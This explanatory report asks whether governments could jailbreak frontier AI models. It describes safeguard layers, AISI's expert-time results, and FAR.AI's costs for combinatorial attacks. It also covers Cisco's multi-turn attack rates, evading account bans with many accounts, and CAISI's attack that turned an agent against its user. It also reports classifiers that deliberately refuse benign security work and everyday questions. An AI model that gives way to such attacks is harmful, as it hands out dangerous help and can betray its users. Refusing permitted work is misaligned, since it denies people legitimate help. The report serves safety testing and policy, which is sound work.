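# Can governments jailbreak frontier AI models, and could they recruit outsiders to do it?

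## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the four positions a government can be in

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Most people use them through a chat window or a programming interface that the developer runs. A model that can help a student with chemistry or a programmer with a bug may also be able to give detailed information about pathogens or breaking into computer networks, so developers add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop it from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of using the model, that gets it to do what its safeguards should block.

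Governments deal with jailbreaks in four roles. Some agencies test models for weaknesses. Others buy models and find them too restrictive, and others would like to misuse a foreign company's product. In June 2026 the US government also acted as a regulator, restricting a model because of a jailbreak somebody else had found. How hard it is for a government to jailbreak a model, and whether it needs to, depends on its role and the safeguards it faces.

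### The layers between a user and a harmful answer

Developers combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable. To see how the safeguards differ, suppose a library runs an AI assistant that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model was trained on all the novels and can name every murderer.

The first safeguard is refusal training, since a model fresh from its basic training has no habit of declining requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes how developers usually add one. They train the model to imitate examples of good refusals, then reward the answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. The method's weakness is that it changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. Developers can also remove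 dangerous material from the training data, but this has limited benefit because the same biology is used in vaccine research and weapons work, and a model can sometimes infer what was removed.

Classifiers are a second safeguard behind refusal training. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. In the library example, it is a second program that checks every reply for the murderer's name. A classifier typically gives each text a score, roughly the probability that it is harmful, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also turns away more innocent users.

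Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many hacking-related requests that were probably benign, and it calls these unnecessary refusals a "safety margin". When researchers reported a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a stricter one, which caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

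Classifiers have two further limits that matter for governments. First, they cover only the subjects they were built for. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes models with strong protection against biological misuse and much weaker protection elsewhere. Second, classifiers cannot identify who wrote a text. Requests for help with penetration testing, breaking into a system with its owner's permission, look much like requests for help with a crime, so a classifier that blocks criminals also blocks a government's own security staff. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classes such work as "high-risk dual use" and expects to block it until it has better ways of limiting access to trustworthy users.

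Refusal training and classifiers mostly work during a conversation, while account monitoring works over days and weeks. The company keeps logs, searches them for patterns and has employees review what the automated systems flag. In the library, a librarian goes through the week's conversations and notices that one reader has asked about forty last chapters. Under an archived edition of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company can throttle, suspend or terminate violators' access. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases well, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow, and keeping logs for them to read means users lose some privacy.

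Companies can also check who opens an account, though these checks are fairly crude. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody.

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Anyone can download, run and change the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, so the user controls the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the user can cheaply remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any classifier. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it does not host, and it has no user account to ban.

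### Limits that exist only in a contract

Customers also accept terms of use, which companies often list beside technical limits. A technical limit withholds the answer when the user makes the request. A customer who breaks the terms of use still gets the answer, and the company can react only if it finds out.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to tailor usage restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the remaining protections adequate.

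Two arrangements with the Pentagon show how much the two sorts of limit can differ. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes contract language that permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out certain uses, including unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. It also says that the model runs only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and that security-cleared OpenAI staff stay involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Outsiders cannot inspect this classified deployment, but if OpenAI's description is accurate, a technical safeguard could block a forbidden request.

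Anthropic described much weaker control over its model in an April 2026 court filing from its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that it has no visibility into its technology, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the military has deployed it. The remaining safeguards in such a deployment are the contract and any refusal training the model has. If only the contract forbids a use, the military doesn't need a jailbreak to violate it.

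### What counts as a jailbreak

A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. For example, a reader might find a way to get the library assistant to name the murderer in one particular novel, but the same approach fails on every other book. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, at least within one domain such as biology or hacking. In the library, it would get the assistant to name the murderer in any crime novel.

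Sources differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single prompt, for many prompts in one domain, and across several domains. Breadth matters because an attacker who wants help with a long project needs many different answers from the model, and a jailbreak that works for a single prompt gets only one.

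Anthropic adds a lesser category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifiers but reaches only material in the safety margin. In the library example, the assistant reveals the name of the detective's dog, which the filter had blocked only as a precaution. The company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 into this category. Similarly, when a hacker claimed publicly to have broken the model, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. That is a sensible test of danger, but the company is applying it to its own product, and a government may well apply it differently.

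A red team looks for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. The usual measure of its work is expert time, the hours of skilled effort needed to find a working jailbreak. Outsiders can take part through a bug bounty, which pays for reports of weaknesses. A company can protect these researchers with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

Some testers have privileged access, which ordinary users lack. The library might give an inspector the list of words its filter looks for, or a switch that turns the filter off. A developer can go further and supply an unrestricted model, a version without some or all of its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. At its release, only a small number of trusted organisations received it, for defensive security work.

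### Why the boundary always has errors

Developers have no complete rule for which requests a model should refuse, so they collect examples of requests to allow and requests to refuse, and training fits a boundary between the two groups. The number of possible requests is practically unlimited, so the model also has to classify requests that match none of the examples exactly. More and better examples make the boundary more accurate, but as CNAS puts it, "no model generalizes perfectly". The model will always allow some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones, and a stricter threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Adding a second classifier helps because an attacker must then find a request that both systems get wrong, but the classifier also learns its boundary from examples and so makes errors of its own.

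Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested when it published its trends report. Safeguards can still make jailbreaks hard to find and short-lived. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen the time between a dangerous capability appearing and everyone having easy access to it, and that defenders can use that time.

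### Four positions

A government can hold more than one of the following positions at once. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce was restricting Fable 5 while its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the smaller American counterpart of AISI, was testing the model's safeguards. The Pentagon was a customer of OpenAI at the time.

A government tester works at the company's invitation to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Its staff pose as attackers, so refusal training and classifiers are meant to block them, but account bans hardly matter because the company invited them. Testers can also get extensive access. Anthropic, for example, has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company engineers working alongside the evaluators.

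Most importantly, a tester needs only one success for a report, and failed attempts take only time. For example, using invented numbers, if each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one jailbreak.

A government that is a paying customer wants fewer limits on work it considers lawful. It has a contract, lawyers and sometimes a copy of the model on a classified network. If the company insists on keeping safeguards that get in the way, the obvious first step is to ask the company to remove them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers giving versions with reduced safeguards to verified users, such as medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens. A company may refuse, as OpenAI says it does with requests for a model with "guardrails off". The customer could then try a jailbreak, but it would be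 attacking its supplier under its own name and might lose the contract.

A hostile foreign government has the hardest task. It comes in as an ordinary user, presumably under a false identity, with no inside knowledge of the safeguards, and every layer applies to it. It also needs more than a tester does, since a hacking campaign or a weapons project may require hundreds of answers over weeks without the company noticing. Even a universal jailbreak solves only part of this problem. If each harmful request had a one percent chance of exposing the account (again an invented figure), a user who made 200 requests would have about a 13 percent chance of still having the account at the end. A state can replace a lost account, but by then the company may have seen the jailbreak and blocked it. Account monitoring, which barely affects a tester, is perhaps the most serious obstacle for a hostile government.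 Anthropic says it has shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. A hostile government that can make do with a weaker model can avoid all these layers by downloading an open-weight one.

A government acting as a regulator must decide whether a jailbreak someone else has found is dangerous enough to justify action against the company. It does not have to get past any safeguards, but it lacks evidence, which may reach it second-hand, and an agreed measure of severity. Two such measures were in draft by late 2026. Anthropic proposed a five-step scale, from informational to critical, that adds up scores for how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum's first version, reported by Kumari in *Explained* in November,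 uses four very similar factors and is open for comment until December 21, 2026.

A regulator will find capability gain the hardest factor to judge from a report alone, because it depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

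Both scales come from the industry whose products they grade. CNAS wants the government to check jailbreaks itself, with CAISI and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported one and trying it on other companies' models before anyone decides on a response. Without that capacity, a regulator has to decide whether to believe the people who found the jailbreak or the company that would lose sales.

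## How long government testers take to break a model's safeguards

Most of the public evidence on whether a government can jailbreak frontier models comes from AISI. Its testers had broken every system they tried by December 2025, when the trends report came out, and they found more universal jailbreaks in 2026. Since the testers have always succeeded so far, the more useful results are about how long it takes them.

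AISI reports that these jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and incorrect scientific answers are not much use to an attacker.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two leading models, which it does not name, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and over 7 hours to break the later model's, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to additional safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

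The two times measure different kinds of work, however. On the earlier model, the tester looked up a publicly known attack and applied it, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. On the later model, the tester had to invent a new attack. Much of the 40-fold increase may therefore reflect only that published attacks had stopped working. That is still a real improvement, because it stops everyone who can only copy attacks, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the new one. But the increase is weaker evidence of how much harder the job became for an expert who would have invented an attack in either case.

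AISI also cautions that this comparison measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, which does not show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have followed them.

### Why the times vary so much

Xander Davies gives rough times for other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work. These times vary about as much as those for the two models above.

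| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of request (same model) | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Company (latest models) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The type of request matters because companies choose which subjects to defend. A company can accurately report strong results for biology while a user posts real screenshots of the same model producing other forbidden material. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, since a strict classifier annoys fewer people. Very few customers need help growing a dangerous virus, but many programmers look for security flaws in code as part of their work.

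The same difference appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of harmful examples. The system flagged 94.8 percent of the biological examples and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones, so it missed almost four times as large a share in cybersecurity. The two sets may not be equally hard, so the ratio is rough. But jailbreakers look for requests that the system misses, and there seem to be more of them in cybersecurity.

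Some harmful requests do not need a jailbreak. AISI found that models answered certain malicious requests directly, within subjects that were otherwise well defended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test by SecureBio, an outside evaluator, of the fully safeguarded model, which came out in September. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the July family. About one request in six still got a substantive answer, though SecureBio had noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers vary a good deal in risk.

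Testers have to break the model they are assigned, but an attacker who only needs a capable model can pick the company with the weakest safeguards, so the relevant attack time is closer to 30 minutes than to five hours. AISI's attacks on open-weight models took about as little time as its attacks on the poorly defended closed models.

### Smarter models are not much harder to break

Davies says that people in his field once hoped more intelligent models would recognise tricks more easily. AISI checked this by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan.

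The relationship was very weak. In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA scores account for about 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to do slightly better. He considers GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might show a somewhat stronger relationship. Even so, the effect looks tiny beside the 40-fold difference between the two models in the biology tests, which he attributes to deliberate investment by the companies.

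A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve with it, because the model may be able to interpret exchanges that its smaller classifier cannot.

A model's general test scores are a poor guide to how hard it will be for a government to jailbreak. The time and money its developer has spent on safeguards are a better guide, and so is whether the developer switched on its best safeguards for that model.

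### GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026 the published tests shifted towards hacking. AISI examined the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert time. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a long task. AISI did not verify OpenAI's final fix, so the result doesn't show how well the final version would have held up.

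Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies reported for harmful requests outside biology. The comparison is rough because the models and requests were different, but it suggests that by 2026 OpenAI was guarding against hacking requests about as seriously as companies had guarded against harmful biology requests a year earlier.

AISI's testers needed hours to find jailbreaks for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 and days to find ones for agentic work. This is probably because a long task gives the safeguards many more chances to block it, so the jailbreak has to be much more reliable. If a classifier independently blocked one harmful step in twenty (an invented figure), a single question would get through 95 percent of the time, but a task with fifty such steps would get through only about 8 percent of the time.

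OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its safeguards for GPT-5.6. It says that serious help with hacking takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and that the effort required would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn. It therefore focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on those that work for one task.

OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of testing before the July release, and OpenAI strengthened the system after each one. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some allowed long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them, and they did not seem to reduce the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI called the model's safeguards its most robust yet, and they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on its previous models.

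By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Blocking a known attack is much easier than blocking the next one. In OpenAI's own tests before the launch, its best automatically discovered jailbreak succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after the company added new protections.

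### What is known about the newest models

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to have stronger safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations tested them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policy forbids without making it much worse at the task. The testers had more help than an ordinary user because they could see which parts of the safeguards had blocked them.

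This is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the GPT-5.6 result because the safeguards section of the Astra card contains no jailbreak test by AISI, the team that kept getting past the safeguards in July. In its own searches, OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and it then acted to block those jailbreaks. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them hard to find.

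OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version. The attacks were designed to break earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer to new attacks by taking half of them from an attacking system whose output it had not used in training. Astra also did better against attackers that could adjust their approach during a conversation. The improvement is probably real, but the size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI chose the attacks.

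Progress on safeguards can also reverse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how both of these later models handle high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". This is consistent with AISI's finding that more capable models are not automatically more robust.

The time AISI published for GPT-6.2 Astra measures how long the model took to hack a simulated company network, not how long testers took to break its safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the hack took as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI tested a version without the public model's protections against cyberattacks, so nobody had to jailbreak it first.

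For Anthropic's recent models, most public statements come from the company itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September, says the company had not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's scale, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the four lower levels. It also covers only what the company had found by the release date, before most outsiders could try to break the safeguards.

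Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. The classifiers may have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or they may be missing more dangerous ones. Outsiders could tell which if the same red team attacked both versions and published how long each took to break. AISI tested the underlying model before release, but testing a model's capabilities is separate from testing its safeguards.

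### What the American testers have done

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has been evaluating OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities since at least 2024. In July 2025 it also attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

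CAISI's attack was serious, but it turned the model against its user, whereas the jailbreaks AISI looks for get the model to give its user forbidden help. A government could want a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, or an attack like CAISI's to spy on someone who uses an AI agent. OpenAI does not say how many hours CAISI's work took, so it cannot be compared with AISI's times. The attack does show that the American agency has staff who can pair ordinary hacking with attacks on AI models, and that a weakness that looks harmless alone may matter when combined with another.

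### What expert time leaves out

Davies calls the time his team needs to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones. There are several reasons to agree that the metric is rough.

Expert time is counted from when the tester starts working on the model, so it leaves out the years the team spent learning its trade and building up a stock of attacks. OpenAI says its private red teams carry their knowledge over from one launch to the next. A new government team would presumably need more than seven hours to break a model that AISI can break in seven. Because testers' skills grow, it is also harder to compare times from different years. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team also comes up with more sophisticated attacks. If the safeguards and the attackers both improve, expert time can stay the same even though the safeguards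 are much stronger against everyone else.

The count of expert hours also excludes machine time. AISI combined manual work with automated attacks when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. If a person spends an hour setting up an automated search that then runs all night, only that hour counts as expert time. Better automation could therefore lower the number even if the safeguards stayed the same.

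Luck also affects these results, since a published time usually comes from a single search. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs seven hours on average. About one search in four would end within two hours, and almost as many would take longer than ten. Under that assumption, a difference between six hours for one model and seven for another could easily be chance. A difference between ten minutes and seven hours is harder to explain that way, because only about one search in forty would finish within ten minutes.

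Measures of how long experts take to find a jailbreak leave out how quickly others can then use it, which is the most important omission in practice. Using a jailbreak that somebody else has found can take minutes, as AISI's test of the earlier biology model showed. If a jailbreak that took seven hours to find leaks, anyone who reads about it can use it in ten minutes until the company blocks it. How fast companies learn of new jailbreaks and fix them therefore matters at least as much as how long the first one takes to find.

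### Help from the inside, and no risk of a ban

AISI's testers also have access that an outside attacker would not. For tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that began in May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and model versions with some protections removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the safety model that decides whether to block a conversation. For GPT-5.6, their access included the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

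A government tester who is told after every prompt why the filter did or did not block the reply can correct the next attempt. An ordinary user sees only a refusal and has to guess which safeguard caused it.

OpenAI says of the GPT-5.6 results that real attackers would not have this information. The objection is fair. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that its own red team gets a "significant advantage" from reading the model's reasoning and the internal policies. But it does not say how many hours the access saved AISI. Two equally skilled teams could attack the same model, one with the extra access and one without it, to measure the difference. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the published times are best read as how long a skilled team needs with the company's help. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, but how much longer is unknown.

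The testers' other advantage is that their accounts aren't banned. OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI in 2025. Over the following months, the company fixed problems from more than a dozen detailed reports, and new universal jailbreaks became harder to develop. Towards the end, finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings in the monitoring system. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have noticed a malicious user doing the same and eventually banned the account.

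How much this would slow a determined government depends on how many accounts it can get. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developing a jailbreak sets off 500 warnings and that the company bans an account after 20. The attacker then needs 25 accounts. A state can probably get that many, but the company also gets 25 chances to study the unfinished attack and notice that the accounts are connected. Astra also applies stricter refusals to accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so an attacker who attracts attention early may face a harder target than the testers did.

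However, monitoring only helps if it detects the attack. During the same 2025 tests, AISI found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed them, but an attacker who had found one first would have triggered few or no warnings.

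## How much skill, money and automation change the result

AISI's testers are specialists who have their own attacks. Most governments employ nobody like that, so a less experienced agency would have to start from published attacks. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI released a test that gives a fair idea of how well those work.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They gathered 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. The software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team fixed every attack in advance and didn't adjust any based on a model's responses.

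The team tested the attacks on harmful requests from five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped it if it did badly, but the first round still took 60,000 prompts per model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

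### What one expert added

| Model | Random search | Expert-guided search | Increase in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | about 12 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | about 26 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |

Random search tried about 16 attacks on average to find one that worked on Grok, and about 56 on Gemini. The expert needed one or two on Grok and about two on Gemini. The size of the expert's advantage on Gemini is uncertain because random search found only 18 working attacks there. Chance alone means it could be anywhere from about 16 to 40 times. Both comparisons also depend on one person's skill, and another red-teamer might have done better or worse.

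This was a restricted test of expertise. The red-teamer built attacks from the same pieces as the random search, had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies, and did not tailor them to any model. The red-teamer's advantage was knowing which pieces usually work and which go well together. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave puts much of this down to common sense, such as not combining two pieces that do the same job. He adds that small advantages build up. If an attack uses three pieces that are each 20 percent more effective than average, and their effects multiply, the attack is 73 percent more effective.

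This kind of expertise doesn't seem to find weaknesses that random search would miss. Timm and colleagues compared the expert's success rate in each domain with that of random search on Grok and Gemini and found a correlation of 0.93, so the expert did best where random search also did best. Neither found anything on the two stronger models. An agency without this skill could therefore make up for it by paying for more attempts. But many more of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains at once.

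### What $58 pays for

The best-known figures from the test are the costs per universal jailbreak, about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI calculated them by dividing the fees for the random search by the number of jailbreaks the search produced, which implies total fees of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and some of the 63 that worked on Grok may be near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter price, which corrects for near copies and assumes that an attacker tries attacks one at a time on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first reliable one. This price is $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. The quick check on eight requests takes no talent for jailbreaking, yet it cuts the price of a hacking jailbreak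 on Gemini by about 90 percent, to $581 from the roughly $6,200 it would take to put every attack through the full test.

The choice of formula also affects which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the stricter formula, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. The prices are good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to make much finer comparisons.

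In the full report, $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The report therefore doesn't support the launch post's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested".

The biology result may slightly overstate the models' defences, though. Automated graders decided whether each answer was harmful, and when FAR.AI's staff checked a sample by hand, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If those mistakes were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67 percent and failed the 75 percent test. They probably weren't, because the expert-guided search still found ten biology jailbreaks for the previous Grok model, 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked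 over 80 percent of plain biology requests before the model began to answer. Biology is clearly better defended than the other subjects, but the graders may have overlooked a few jailbreaks.

These prices exclude wages, replacement accounts and the toolkit, which took an experienced team to build. Some governments could avoid part of that work because FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to government bodies on request.

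### What zero in 1,500 means

No attack in the test was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading mistakes probably don't explain this, because FAR.AI's staff read 200 answers from two earlier models by the same companies and found no successful jailbreaks.

The two models reached this result in different ways. Fable 5's filters blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters did the same for most requests about biology and hacking, but for at most a fifth of those about chemical weapons, nuclear material or explosives, so the model itself had to refuse the rest. Fable 5's approach inconveniences innocent users more. Gleave says that when he asked how sake ferments, Fable 5 treated the question as biology and passed him to a less capable Claude model.

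Even if every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. The rule of three is the usual way to estimate how high it could be. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which for 1,500 attempts is 0.2 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

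The rule works only if the attempts are independent draws from the same pool. The 500 expert-guided attacks are not, because one person picked them and reused the same favourite pieces, so many of them would tend to fail together. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a limit of 0.3 percent. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000, so the result is consistent with anything from no working attacks in the pool to hundreds of thousands.

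FAR.AI uses the same rule to estimate that a universal jailbreak on either model, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 to find. This is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It is also rough, because FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain in which it found no jailbreak, although the developers charge different prices.

More importantly, the 0.3 percent and $14,200 figures apply only to an attacker who keeps drawing fixed attacks from this pool. If an attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt accordingly, the attempts are no longer independent, and the chance of success should rise as the attacker learns.

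### Why AISI succeeded where this search failed

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI's testers jailbroke it repeatedly, often within hours. GPT-5.5 also withstood FAR.AI's search but not AISI's testing.

The main reason is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. It wanted a minimum standard that every developer could be expected to meet. Gleave says adaptive attacks can be much more powerful. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and invent new ones, and they had inside help from OpenAI.

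Timing may explain some of the difference. By the time FAR.AI ran its tests in mid-July, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported. But AISI expected to find more like them, and Gleave says FAR.AI can still break models of this class. In FAR.AI's experience, finding a universal jailbreak in them takes "order of weeks".

Gleave's estimate of weeks suggests that a skilled team without AISI's advantages would still succeed, but more slowly. The difference between his estimate and AISI's hours isn't a reliable measure of how much OpenAI's help was worth, because Gleave doesn't say whether he means working time or calendar time, and the two teams may have different standards for a jailbreak.

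Resisting published methods and resisting skilled specialists are therefore separate tests, and a model can pass one and fail the other. If a government knows only that a model passed FAR.AI's test, it can conclude that its own generalists would struggle to jailbreak the model, but not that a foreign specialist team would.

### Can software replace the specialist?

If specialists succeed because they can adapt, software that adapts might succeed too. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that repeatedly queries a model and uses the responses to improve the attack. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they excluded.

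Attackers can succeed much more often when they adapt over several turns. *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the technology company Cisco, compares single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. The success rate rose from 2.74 percent to 24.68 percent against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19 percent to 11.16 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. It rose from about 18 percent to 73 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, which would be a lot of work for people to type by hand.

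Several caveats apply to these figures. Cisco sells security products, and the models are older than the ones FAR.AI tested. The rates also measure how often attacks succeeded, and a successful attack is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Adaptation didn't always help, since all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts.

Cisco also found that turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of the longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. If users can choose the setting, attackers will turn reasoning off, so the success rate without reasoning is the one that matters for security.

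Gleave thinks automated search works best when a person has already done part of the job. He believes people are still better than AI agents at recognising an attack that will work on many different requests, while automated search tends to end up with one that works only in a narrow area. That is a serious limitation when the goal is a universal jailbreak, which has to work broadly. However, Gleave runs a team of human red-teamers, and no measurement in FAR.AI's report supports his view. A proper comparison would give an AI attacker and a human team the same model and the same budget.

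Automation also helps defenders. A developer can run a search like FAR.AI's before releasing a model, for a few thousand dollars in computing, and block whatever it finds. OpenAI did something similar with its own automated search before it released GPT-5.6. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses that are easy to find this way are also easy to patch. Cheap automated attacks should therefore keep working mainly against developers who haven't run them on their own models. An attacker targeting other developers needs a more expensive search or a person with new ideas.

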